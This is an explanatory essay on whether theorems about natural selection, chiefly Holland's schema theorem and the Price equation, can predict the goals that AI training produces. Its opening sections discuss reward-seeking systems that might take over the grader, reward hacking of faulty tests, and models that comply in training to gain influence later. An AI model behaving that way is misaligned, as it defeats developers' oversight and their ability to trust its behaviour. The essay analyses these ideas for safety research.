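# Can theorems about natural selection predict the goals that AI training produces?

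## The argument from natural selection to an AI's goals

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat training an AI system as a kind of natural selection, the process by which traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. In training, developers similarly choose a score, usually called the reward, and an automatic procedure repeatedly changes the system so that its behaviour scores higher. If training selects for high reward, what follows about the trained system's goals?

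People have drawn very different conclusions from the comparison. Some expect training to produce a system that wants reward. Others expect it to produce one that wants something else, since natural selection favoured reproduction but produced humans who choose to have no children. Others look at competition among many AI systems and expect the selfish ones to prevail. All these answers rely on some claim about selection in general. Two well-known general mathematical results about selection are the schema theorem, which the computer scientist John Holland proved in the 1970s for a search method modelled on evolution, and the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and which describes how the average value of a trait changes in a population.

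### Selection and training

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection as variation, retention and differential fitness. Individuals differ, later individuals resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and some variants spread faster than others. Suppose a population has 50 green beetles, which leave three offspring each, and 50 brown beetles, which leave one each. Fitness is the score that determines how many copies of an individual enter the next generation, so it is three for green beetles and one for brown. If offspring have their parent's colour, the next generation contains 150 green beetles and 50 brown ones, and the green share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If every newborn is equally likely to be green or brown, the share stays near 50 per cent however many offspring the green beetles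 leave. If all the beetles are green at the start, the share cannot change until a mutation produces a new colour.

Nothing in these conditions refers to genes or even to living things, which is why people apply them to software.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers do not write these numbers by hand. They choose a measure of error, the loss L, and run a procedure called gradient descent. At each step the procedure works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers it:

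θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters before the step and θ′ for the parameters after it, ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, and η sets the length of the step. This process adjusts a single set of numbers to lower L, and nothing reproduces or dies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, still liken it to natural selection. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, describes both processes as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior".

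Reinforcement learning (RL) comes closer to selection. The system produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the outputs with high reward more probable. A model's policy is the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs for each input. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe one step of GRPO, an RL method for language models. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, the model writes a group of answers to each, every answer receives a reward, and the parameters change according to how each answer scored relative to its group. One of their experiments used 16 arithmetic questions per step and eight answers per question. Suppose that two of the eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the other six earn 0. The group average is 0.25, so the correct answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The update makes the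 correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, and the next batch of answers comes from the changed policy.

So RL does have a population, if a slightly odd one. Soubki and colleagues treat each pair of prompt and answer as an individual and its probability as its share of the population, which means that a training step changes the shares much as a breeding season does among the beetles. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes a tighter correspondence: some RL algorithms follow the replicator equation, a standard model of pure selection. In that equation the share xᵢ of type i changes at the rate

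xᵢ(fᵢ − F)

where fᵢ is the fitness of the type and F the average fitness of the population. In the RL version, the types are the actions open to the system, the shares are their probabilities, and the expected return from an action takes the place of fitness.

But an answer to an arithmetic question has no goals, so a conclusion about goals requires a claim about whatever inside the network produced the answer. Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, therefore applies selection to "cognitive patterns", which are computations in the network that gain or lose influence over its behavior. Hendrycks applies it to whole AI systems, whose fitness is the degree to which companies and other users copy, imitate and adopt them. Writers use the word "selection" for all of these, but a theorem about the shares of answers in a policy need not hold for computations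 inside a network or for products in a market.

### Three inferences

For the arguments below, a system "wants" an outcome if it pursues that outcome even in situations that training did not contain. The simplest of them, inference (a), goes straight from what training selects for to what the system wants:

1. Training selects for X.
2. A process that selects for X produces systems that want X.
3. Therefore the trained system wants X.

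If X is reward, the conclusion is alarming, because a system that wants reward for its own sake might prefer taking control of the grader to doing its task. The same three steps give a comforting conclusion if X is friendly behaviour, since they imply that repeatedly selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way will produce friendly AIs. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes this as the intuition that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to defeat. In both versions the crucial inference is step 2, which is where (a) needs a general result about selection.

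Turner (2022) rejects this inference outright in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it, so the inference is not valid in general. Turner later recalled on the website TurnTrout that prominent thinkers in 2022 confidently forecast disaster from RL because they assumed trained systems would optimize reward, and named Yudkowsky's essay "List of Lethalities" as an example. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms.

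Inference (b) turns Turner's counterexample into a forecast:

1. Training selects for X.
2. Natural selection selected for reproduction and produced humans, who mostly want other things.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the respects that brought this about.
4. Therefore the trained system will probably want something other than X.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue this way. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of taste. A liking for sweet and fatty food led people to eat healthily in the ancestral environment, but it no longer does now that they have invented fast food. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) provide terms for this argument by distinguishing what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in but has no goals of its own. A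 human brain has goals, but they are not what evolution selected it for. In a footnote, they call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

One case of selection for X that produces a creature with other wants is enough to show that step 2 of (a) is not a universal law, and this takes no theorem. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* defends this modest use of the analogy, saying that evolution is a good example of how a model trained on some reward need not have that reward as its goal. The conclusion of (b) is a forecast, and its "probably" needs more support than one example. It depends on step 3, and a general result would have to specify which features of a selection process produce the mismatch, so that one could check whether training has them. Critics of (b) concentrate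 on this step. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence from trained AIs has made such a broad analogy obsolete.

Inferences (a) and (b) both start from the premise that training selects for X, but they reach opposite conclusions. That premise alone therefore cannot determine what the system wants. A theorem supporting either inference would need a further assumption, such as one about the situations that training covers or the computations that the network already contains when RL begins.

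Inference (c) concerns a population of AI systems in the world:

1. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble those they derive from, and some spread faster than others.
2. Wherever these conditions hold, natural selection operates.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. Therefore the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

This is Hendrycks's argument in outline. A system is "selfish" here if it acts in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Inference (c) therefore needs no claim about what the system wants. It relies on general results twice. For step 2, Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which does not refer to biology. Step 3 is a claim about which traits have high fitness, and that varies with the environment.

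Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in interviews recorded between 2016 and 2019, which Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine* before rejecting Hendrycks's version. They object to step 3, arguing that developers who decide which AIs to copy can favour obedient ones, just as humans have bred animals for docility. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He and Friederich do accept a conditional version of the argument, that AIs would be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios in *Evolvable AI* (2026), but they are less reassured by the breeder scenario. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that people who select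 AIs can judge them only by their behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

### High reward and the intended goal

A general result about selection might predict that training will produce a system that gets high reward. Or it might predict that a system that gets high reward will have the intended goal, which is the one its developers want it to pursue both in training and in new situations. These two predictions need separate support.

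Neither natural selection nor RL can be assumed to find the best result available. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that selection guarantees rising average fitness only if mutation rates are very low. If the beetle population starts with 90 green and 10 brown, and copying errors turn half the offspring of green beetles brown, the next generation has 135 green beetles and 145 brown. Average fitness drops from 2.8 to about 1.96, even though each green beetle had three times as many offspring as each brown one. Some theorems guarantee that RL converges to the best possible policy, but Turner points out that they rest on conditions that real systems do not meet, since an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. Mallen adds that many current models probably finish RL without certain kinds of reward hacking, which means scoring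 well in a way that the developers did not want. These hacks would have earned more reward, but the models never happened to try them during training. In such cases, the developers benefit from RL's failure to find the highest reward.

Suppose the search does succeed. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A system that heads for doors and a system that heads for red things collect the same reward in every training maze, so their training reward can't distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first system would head for the doors and the second for the red objects. Turner generalizes the point: selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward.

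A more capable system has more candidate motives. In Mallen's simplest model of training, the highest score could go to a system that seeks reward, one that complies because it wants influence later for some long-term purpose, or one with a mix of narrower drives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that the difference matters because identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on the motive behind it.

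The reward itself can also differ from what the developers intended. In Mallen's example, a coding system earns reward for each test its program passes, but some of the tests are wrong. A system that writes the intended program scores lower than one that also satisfies the faulty tests. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the reward and the developers' intention the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the system's own objective and the reward the inner alignment problem. When the reward is faulty, a more effective search can move the system further from the intended goal.

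The schema theorem addresses the question of search. White (2018) says in *An overview of schema theory* that the theory's purpose is to give a theoretical justification for the effectiveness of genetic algorithms, which search by repeatedly selecting, recombining and mutating a population of candidate solutions. In the maze with red doors, even a perfect justification of this kind would predict that the system reaches the door, but not whether it seeks doors or red things.

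## What the schema theorem says and how it is proved

Holland's theorem covers a single generation of one search method, the genetic algorithm. Given the current population and the fitness of every member, it sets a lower limit on the expected number of copies of a pattern in the next population. Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, recounts that Holland invented genetic algorithms in the 1960s to study adaptation in general rather than to solve particular engineering problems. His 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* set out the theory, and almost all theoretical work on genetic algorithms built on it for about two decades.

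### One generation of the algorithm

The algorithm represents every candidate solution as a string of L bits. For a machine with three dials, 10 bits per dial would give each dial 1,024 settings, and L would be 30. The first population of N strings is usually random. The user supplies a function that assigns each string a fitness, which is never negative. Whitley, in *A Genetic Algorithm Tutorial* (1994), describes one generation of the standard version, which has three steps:

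1. Selection: the algorithm draws N strings from the current population, with replacement. The chance of drawing a string is proportional to its fitness, so a string with twice the average fitness gets two copies on average.
2. Crossover: the algorithm pairs the drawn strings at random. With probability pc it cuts both members of a pair at the same randomly chosen place and swaps their tails. If it cuts 11010011 and 00101110 after the fifth bit, the offspring are 11010110 and 00101011.
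3. Mutation: the algorithm flips each bit with a small probability pm, typically below 1 per cent.

Holland's original version could also reverse a stretch of a string, but the theorem leaves this operation out.

A schema is a pattern such as `1**0`, in which an asterisk matches either bit. The strings 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110 all match it. The order o(H) of a schema H is the number of positions it fixes, and its defining length d(H) is the distance between the first and last of them. So `1**0` has order 2 and defining length 3, while `****1**0**10**` has order 4 and defining length 7. Write m(H,t) for the number of strings in generation t that match H, and f(H,t) for the observed average fitness of those strings. This average depends on which matching strings are in the population, so a schema's fitness can change from one generation to the next even if no string's fitness does.

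### The derivation

Let F(t) be the mean fitness of the whole population. A single draw picks a given string with a probability equal to its fitness divided by the total, N·F(t). Adding this up over all the strings that match H gives m(H,t)·f(H,t) / (N·F(t)), and N draws therefore produce an expected

m(H,t) · f(H,t)/F(t)

copies. This part of the theorem is exact. Without crossover and mutation it is the whole theorem, and it gives the same answer as the beetle example: 50 green beetles in 100, with a fitness of 3 against a mean of 2, become an expected 75 in 100.

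The actual count differs from the expected one by chance. Whitley shows a single round of selection on 21 strings with fitnesses from 0 to 2 and a mean of 1. Ten of the strings have a 1 in the third position and an average fitness of 1.3, so the expected number after selection is 13, and the round produced 14. Eleven have a 0 in the second position and an average fitness of 0.99, so the expected number is 10.9, and the round produced 9. The theorem concerns only the expected number, which exists for a population of any size, so it does not require an infinite population, although some descriptions say it does.

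Crossover can break up a schema. A string has L − 1 places where a cut can fall, and d(H) of them lie between the schema's first and last fixed positions. A cut anywhere else leaves all the fixed bits together in one of the two offspring, so the copy survives. The proof pessimistically assumes that every cut between those positions destroys the schema, so a selected copy disappears with probability at most pc·d(H)/(L − 1).

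To survive mutation, a copy must keep all o(H) of its fixed bits. The probability of this is (1 − pm) raised to the power o(H), which is never less than 1 − pm·o(H). Multiplying the two survival probabilities and dropping a small positive product gives the theorem:

E[m(H,t+1)] ≥ m(H,t) · f(H,t)/F(t) · [1 − pc·d(H)/(L − 1) − pm·o(H)]

where E stands for the expected value. White and Whitley keep the mutation factor as a power, which makes the bound very slightly tighter.

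Suppose that strings have 20 bits, that 10 strings in the population match a schema of order 2, and that their average fitness is 20 per cent above the population's. Let pc be 0.7 and pm be 0.01. Selection alone raises the expected count to 12. If the defining length is 3, the bracket is 1 − 0.7 × 3/19 − 0.02, or about 0.87, and the theorem guarantees an expected count of at least 10.4. At a defining length of 4 the bound is 9.99, just below the current count, and at 10 the bracket is 0.61 and the bound is 7.3. The schema may still grow in these last two cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

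### What the inequality leaves out

The pessimistic assumption about crossover is often false. Whitley's example is the schema `11*****`. If crossover cuts 1110101 after the first bit and joins it with 0100000, one offspring is 1100000, which still matches because 0100000 supplies the second 1. Crossover can also produce a match from two strings that don't match, such as 1000000 and 0100000 cut at the same place. Mutation can create new copies too. The theorem is an inequality because it leaves out all these gains.

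Stephens and Waelbroeck (1997), in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, put the gains back. When crossover cuts inside a schema, an offspring matches the schema exactly when one parent matches the part to the left of the cut and the other matches the part to the right. The algorithm draws the two parents independently, so the probability of this is a simple product. Let P(H,t) be the share of the population that matches H and P′ the expected share after selection. If there is no mutation, the expected share in the next generation is

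P(H,t+1) = P′(H,t) − pc/(L − 1) · Σₖ [P′(H,t) − P′(Aₖ,t)·P′(Bₖ,t)]

The sum runs over the d(H) cuts inside the schema, and Aₖ and Bₖ are the parts of H to the left and right of cut k. Holland's bound keeps only the first term in the bracket and ignores the product.

*The Exact Schema Theorem* (Wright, 2011) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The population is 00110, 00111, 01010, 01101 and 10101, with fitnesses 5, 3, 4, 1 and 7, and the crossover rate pc is one half. The first two strings match `*0*1*`. Their average fitness is 4, the same as the population's, so selection leaves the expected count at 2. Two of the four possible cuts fall between the schema's two fixed positions, so Holland's bound is 1.5. After selection, the expected share of strings with a 0 in the second position is 0.75, and the share with a 1 in the fourth is 0.6. A cut between those positions therefore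 produces a match with probability 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, which is higher than the schema's own share of 0.40. Crossover thus creates more copies than it destroys, and the exact expected count is about 2.06.

In the exact equation, every additional place where crossover can cut a schema brings a possible gain as well as a loss. Holland's bound includes d(H) only as a loss, so people took the theorem to show that genetic algorithms generally favour short schemata. For a schema with two fixed positions, the gain and the loss are both proportional to the distance between those positions. If the two bits occur together less often than expected from their separate shares, crossover helps the schema, and it helps more when the bits are far apart.

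Ordinary fitness functions produce this situation. For example, in a population of random 8-bit strings whose fitness is the number of 1s they contain, the mean fitness is 4. Strings with a 1 in a particular position average 4.5, and selection raises their share from 0.5 to 0.5625. Strings with 1s in two particular positions average 5, and their share rises from 0.25 to 0.3125. The product of the two single shares is 0.3164, slightly more than 0.3125. If pc is 1, crossover therefore makes pairs of 1s at opposite ends of the string about 1 per cent more common than adjacent pairs in the first generation.

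Stephens, Waelbroeck and Aguirre, in *Schemata as Building Blocks*, found an advantage of about this size in simulations of the same problem with 5,000 strings, averaged over 30 runs. Pairs of 1s were about equally common at every distance without crossover, but with crossover, pairs that were further apart were more common. The growth advantage of the long schemata lasted for about six generations and then reversed. In another experiment, they gave extra fitness to 1s that were close together, and crossover cancelled the effect. Short schemata did benefit from crossover on a problem designed to be deceptive, where 11 was the best value for any pair of bits, 00 the second best, and a single 1 the worst. These problems are small and the effect is modest, but the results refute the claim that short schemata are favoured whatever the fitness function.

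Stephens and Waelbroeck also describe a case in which crossover largely undoes selection. Two fixed positions lie at opposite ends of the string. Strings with 11 or 00 at these positions have fitness 1, and strings with 01 or 10 have fitness 0, so every parent is 11 or 00. If pc is 1, half of the parent pairs in the steady state contain one of each, and all the offspring of those pairs are 01 or 10. Half of every generation therefore has fitness 0.

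### How the theorem became an explanation

According to Whitley, most newcomers to genetic algorithms ask why the process should do anything useful, and the most common answer comes from Holland. Heitzinger's *Schemata and the Schema Theorem* (2003) gives a typical version of that answer. It presents the theorem as the theoretical background for "why genetic algorithms work so well in practice", and concludes that short, low-order schemata of above-average fitness receive exponentially increasing numbers of trials. Altenberg's *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (1995) rejects the whole explanation, but the theorem supports some parts of it much better than others.

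One part is implicit parallelism. A string of L bits matches 2ᴸ schemata, so measuring its fitness provides a little evidence about all of them. Holland's followers often say that a population of N strings processes on the order of N³ schemata in each generation. The argument for this figure counts a schema as properly sampled only if it has a minimum number of copies, say eight. In a random population of 64 strings, a schema of order 3 has eight copies on average. If the strings are 64 bits long, there are 333,312 schemata of order 3, more than 64³ (262,144).

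The arithmetic is correct for strings of at least 64 bits and populations between 64 and about a million. It cannot hold in general, because strings of length L have only 3ᴸ schemata, and the claimed count would exceed that number in a large enough population. Whitley's more serious objection is that the argument only counts the schemata that are well represented at the start. It does not show that the algorithm can evaluate hundreds of thousands of overlapping schemata independently, or what happens to them once selection has made the population less random.

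The other part is the building block hypothesis, which is that good genetic algorithms combine building blocks into better solutions. White defines a building block as a short, low-order schema with above-average fitness. The theorem seems to explain why building blocks spread, since they are the schemata whose growth it is most likely to guarantee, but it doesn't show that they combine into better solutions. As White points out, it has no term for how crossover uses building blocks to construct a solution, and in Holland's proof crossover only disrupts schemata.

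The exact equation does better here, because its product term describes how crossover assembles a schema from two smaller ones. Those can come from still smaller ones, down to single bits, which crossover cannot break. Stephens and Waelbroeck regard this as a general form of the building block hypothesis. But the equation describes how any schema can arise from its parts, whether or not those parts are fit or short.

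Researchers had devised "Royal Road" functions that should have suited the hypothesis. These functions give high fitness to strings containing particular blocks of 1s, so that a genetic algorithm could find the blocks separately and then join them. But Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, report that a simple hill climber had beaten the genetic algorithm on one of these functions. The hill climber keeps a single string, flips one bit at random, and accepts the change unless it lowers the fitness. They then analysed an idealized genetic algorithm that is significantly faster than the hill climber, and asked which of its features a real one could have. So recombining blocks can speed up a search under the right conditions, but the growth of fit schemata does not by itself create those conditions.

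### Exponential growth

The claim of exponential growth matters most for predictions about the outcome of a long process, because it takes the theorem from one generation to many. Suppose that the losses are negligible and that the fitness of a schema always exceeds the population's mean by the same fraction c. Then each generation multiplies its expected count by 1 + c, and

m(H,t) = m(H,0) · (1 + c)ᵗ

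The theorem does not imply that c stays constant. It contains f(H,t) and F(t), the averages for the present generation, but does not determine their values in the next.

In a population of fixed size, c cannot stay the same for long. Ten copies with a constant advantage of 20 per cent would become 107 copies after 13 generations, which is impossible if the population has 100 members. The advantage shrinks because a spreading schema raises the mean fitness that the theorem compares it with. If the schema's members keep a fitness of 1.2 and all the others keep 0.978, the mean is 1 at the start, and after 13 generations of selection the schema has about 61 copies. Altenberg allows for this by saying that the growth is exponential "when rare".

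A schema's advantage can turn into a disadvantage. Consider a population of 100 two-bit strings with 25 copies of each kind. The strings 10 and 11 have fitness 3, 01 has fitness 4, and 00 has fitness 0. The schema `1*` has an average fitness of 3 and the population mean is 2.5, so the schema starts with an advantage of 20 per cent. Under selection alone, its expected count rises from 50 to 60. Selection also eliminates 00, so the other 40 strings are now all 01. The mean has risen to 3.4, and `1*` is about 12 per cent below it. Leaving chance aside, its count falls to 53 in the next generation, then to 46, and eventually to zero, although the theorem is correct at every step. There is the same gap in arguing that a disposition will dominate a finished AI system because it earned above-average reward early in training, since competing dispositions may be improving faster.

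The example also refutes what White calls the static building block hypothesis, which says that a genetic algorithm should converge on whichever competing schema has the highest average fitness over all its possible strings. Here `1*` averages 3 and `0*` averages 2, yet the search ends at `01`. White considers this hypothesis far too strong and complains that critics have often attacked it as though it were the building block hypothesis itself.

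A better theorem might justify the long-run reading. Stephens and Waelbroeck state their theorem in terms of an "effective fitness", which they define so that a schema's share always grows by the ratio of its effective fitness to the population's mean. They say that schemata with above-average effective fitness receive an "exponentially" increasing number of trials, but they put the word in quotation marks because the exponent is constant only in very simple cases. Effective fitness depends on the current shares of the schema and its parts, so calculating the exponent requires knowing how the population changes over time. White is more optimistic and says that later work by Riccardo Poli, in particular a "Recursive Conditional Schema Theorem", fully resolves the objection that the schema theorem cannot be applied recursively. Poli's theorem is a different result from Holland's and needs more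 probability theory.

Another way to predict many generations ahead is to follow every possible string instead of a few schemata. A string's fitness does not change as the population does, so the problem of shifting averages disappears. But the number of equations doubles with each additional bit, and Whitley considered the approach practical only for strings of up to about 15 bits, a length that requires 32,768 equations.

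## Why a result true for every problem cannot tell success from failure

The schema theorem holds for every fitness function. It applies equally to a genetic algorithm that does no better than chance and to one that is closing in on an excellent solution, so it cannot explain why some searches succeed.

Take a class of problem instances, meaning particular fitness functions or training tasks, and suppose that a search method succeeds on some of them and fails on others. Let T be a result that is true of all of them. A forecaster facing a new instance starts with some odds, say three to one in favour of success. By Bayes' rule, learning T multiplies those odds by

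P(T | success) / P(T | failure)

Both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay at three to one. A proof of T might correct a forecaster who had reasoned badly, but it would do so whether the search was good or bad.

The argument applies only to T by itself. A result of the form "if quantity Q is large, the search will improve" can also be true of every instance, including those where Q is zero. Combined with a measurement of Q, it gives a useful forecast, because Q differs between searches that will succeed and those that will fail. The usefulness of any general result about selection therefore depends on whether the quantities in it differ between successes and failures.

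### Two functions, one forecast

The problem appears even in a population of four three-bit strings, 110, 101, 011 and 000. Under function A, a string's fitness is the number of 1s it contains. Function B is the same except that 111 scores 0. None of the four strings is 111, so each has the same fitness under both functions, and every schema average that the algorithm can calculate from the population is also the same.

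The schema `1**` has two copies with an average fitness of 2, and the population mean is 1.5. Crossover cannot disrupt a schema with only one fixed bit, so with a mutation rate of 0.01 the theorem guarantees an expected 2 × 2/1.5 × 0.99, or about 2.64 copies, under both A and B. Every other schema also has the same guarantee under A as under B.

Selection removes 000 and picks each of the other three strings equally often. The last column gives the expected make-up of the next generation if crossover always occurs and nothing mutates.

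| String | Fitness under A | Fitness under B | Share now | Expected share next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/18 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/18 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/18 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 3/18 |
| 101 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 4/18 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 3/18 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4/18 |

More than a fifth of the offspring are 111. This is the best string under A, and the expected mean fitness rises from 1.5 to 2. Under B, 111 ties with 000 as the worst string, and the expected mean falls to 1.33 because recombination lowers it by more than selection raised it.

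Replacing Holland's inequality with an exact equation would not distinguish the two functions any earlier, because the table's last column is already exact and is the same for both. The theorem's forecasts for A and B differ only in the following generation, once 111 is in the population and the algorithm has measured its fitness. If the shares match the table, `1**` is then 12.5 per cent fitter than average under A and about 6 per cent less fit than average under B.

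### Altenberg's argument

Altenberg made this objection in 1995, building on earlier critics. Heinz Mühlenbein had called the schema theorem "almost a tautology" that merely describes proportional selection. Nicholas Radcliffe had pointed out that it holds even if the strings represent solutions at random. If someone scrambles the table that assigns a machine's dial settings to bit strings, two strings that both start with 1 no longer have anything in common that affects how the machine runs. Nobody would then expect a genetic algorithm to do better than trying settings at random. Yet the schema theorem still holds, and a version of it holds even for arbitrary sets of strings that have no pattern in common.

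Altenberg thinks the theorem came to look like an explanation because of the phrase "promising regions of the search space". A schema with above-average fitness counts as a promising region, and the theorem guarantees, within limits, that the algorithm will sample it more. The phrase also suggests that new strings from that region will be good. That requires a separate assumption, that membership in a fit schema is correlated with having fit offspring, and the theorem is true whether or not this assumption holds.

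His counterexample is a needle in a haystack. Suppose one string, the needle, has a fitness of 11 and every other string has a fitness of 1, and that a population of 100 already contains one copy of the needle. The population mean is 1.1. If 50 strings, including the needle, start with a 1, their average fitness is 1.2, and selection raises their expected number to about 54.5. The schema grows as the theorem requires, but when crossover makes a new string that starts with a 1, that string's fitness is almost always 1.

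Altenberg's alternative is to compare the algorithm with random search. Let T(w) be the share of the population that is fitter than some threshold w. Its expected value in the next generation has three parts:

T′(w) = R(w) + B(w) + C(w)

R(w) is the chance that a string picked at random is fitter than w. B(w) is how much the offspring's chance of being fitter than w would exceed R(w) if all parents bred equally. C(w) is the covariance between the fitness of a pair of parents and the chance that their offspring is fitter than w. The algorithm does better than random search only if B(w) + C(w) is positive.

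In the three-bit example, set the threshold at 2. Under function A, a random string scores above 2 with probability 1/8. Crossover without selection would also produce 111 with probability 1/8, so the term B is zero. Selection raises the probability to 2/9, so the term C is about 0.097, and the whole advantage over random search comes from fitter parents having better offspring. Under function B, no string scores above 2, so all three terms are zero. This equation does distinguish the two functions, but only because its user has to supply the fitness of 111.

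Altenberg says a search needs "knowledge" of the fitness function, built into its operators on purpose or by luck. For example, crossover gathers 1s from different parents, which suits a function that rewards every additional 1. The covariance that makes a schema grow is between a parent's fitness and its own membership in the schema, while C is the covariance between a parent's fitness and the quality of its offspring. Because the two are defined independently, schemata can spread rapidly even when the search is making no progress.

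Schemata return when Altenberg works out T′(w) for crossover in particular. He calls the result the "missing" schema theorem. For a cut that divides each string x into parts x₀ and x₁, it is

T′(w) − T(w) = Cov[g(x), v(x)] − Σₓ [p(x) − p(x₀)·p(x₁)] · [g(x) − T(w)] · v(x)

and the full result averages this over the possible cuts. Here g(x) is 1 if x is fitter than w and 0 if not, and p stands for a share of the population. The factor v(x) is the product of the average fitnesses of the two schemata that x₀ and x₁ define, divided by the square of the population mean. The first term is large when strings made of fit schemata are themselves among the fittest. As in the exact schema equation, the second is a gain when a fit string is rarer than the shares of its parts would suggest.

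Under function A, the gain comes entirely from the second term. With a cut after the first bit, 111 consists of `1**`, with a share of 1/2, and `*11`, with a share of 1/4. Both have an average fitness of 2, so v is 4/2.25, and 1/8 × 4/2.25 gives the same 2/9 as before. Under function B, g(111) is 0 and the gain disappears.

This makes the building block hypothesis falsifiable. It also involves far fewer schemata than discussions of implicit parallelism implied, since a single cut can only join complementary pairs that cover the whole string. For 20-bit strings, there are about 2.1 million such schemata, compared with about 3.5 billion that more general forms of crossover could use.

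A high correlation between the fitness of parents and offspring does not guarantee success either. If every offspring's fitness were exactly the average of its parents', the correlation would be perfect, but no offspring would be fitter than its better parent. Altenberg also constructs a case with zero correlation in which the algorithm does very well, because a constant proportion of offspring are fitter than their parents however fit the parents become. Success therefore depends on the top of the distribution of offspring fitness, and he proposes estimating that distribution from a limited sample of a run. His own theorems also hold for every problem, and they cover only one generation at a time. But unlike Holland's, they include the quantity on which success depends, so measuring it gives evidence about whether the algorithm will succeed.

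### Why Newton's laws can predict

Newton's laws are also true of every mechanical system at everyday speeds and sizes, and engineers use them to predict which bridges will stand. If the argument above implied that any result true everywhere is useless for prediction, it would be wrong about Newton's laws.

Newton's laws alone do not determine whether a ball will reach a ledge 15 metres up. The outcome also depends on the speed of the throw and the strength of gravity. Ignoring air resistance, a ball thrown straight up at 20 metres per second rises about 20 metres and reaches the ledge, while one thrown at 15 metres per second rises about 11.5 metres and falls short. The laws show how speed affects height, but they hold for both throws, so like the schema theorem they cannot tell success from failure without facts about the particular case.

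They differ in their inputs. The thrower can measure the ball's speed before the outcome is known, and gravity has practically the same strength at every height the ball will pass, so its position and speed at one moment are enough to calculate the next. Schema averages, by contrast, change with the population and contain no information about strings that nobody has tried. With a rule such as "fitness is the number of 1s", anyone could predict the success under A from the first generation, but that rule is a fact about function A and isn't part of the schema theorem.

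Newton's laws also rule out some possible observations. Combined with his law of gravitation, they predicted an orbit for Mercury that turned out to be slightly wrong. No observation could contradict the schema theorem in this way, because it follows from the definition of the genetic algorithm.

Biologists have had a similar dispute about Hamilton's rule, under which altruism evolves if rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c the cost to the altruist and r their genetic relatedness. Its defenders stress that the version derived from the Price equation is an identity, so it always holds. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, replies that this cannot make it the right rule, because a family of rival rules is just as general.

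He demonstrates the point with simulated populations in which each individual has a genetic score p between 0 and 1. In one of them, expected fitness is 1 + p², so the true linear effect of p is zero. An identity based on a straight line still holds for this population, but it gives a linear effect of 0.984. That number depends on the population. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the same calculation would give about 0.5, so applying the first figure to the second population would be wrong by a factor of two. Van Veelen considers a rule well specified when the quantities it treats as constants stay constant as the population changes, as gravity does for the ball. Costs and benefits can also be defined by what would have happened had the individual behaved differently, and this version of the rule can fail. According to *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, whether it holds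 depends on the fitness function and the structure of the population.

### No free lunch

No theorem can show that genetic algorithms beat random search on every problem. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems for search, under which any two methods that never try the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible fitness functions.

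In the three-bit example, four strings remain after the search has scored 110, 101, 011 and 000. If each is equally likely to score 0, 1, 2 or 3, whatever the known scores are, the expected score of the next string is 1.5 whichever one the search picks. For every function like A, on which moving to 111 improves the score, there is one like B, on which it does not. A true theorem about when genetic algorithms do well must therefore leave some problems out or include a quantity that differs between problems.

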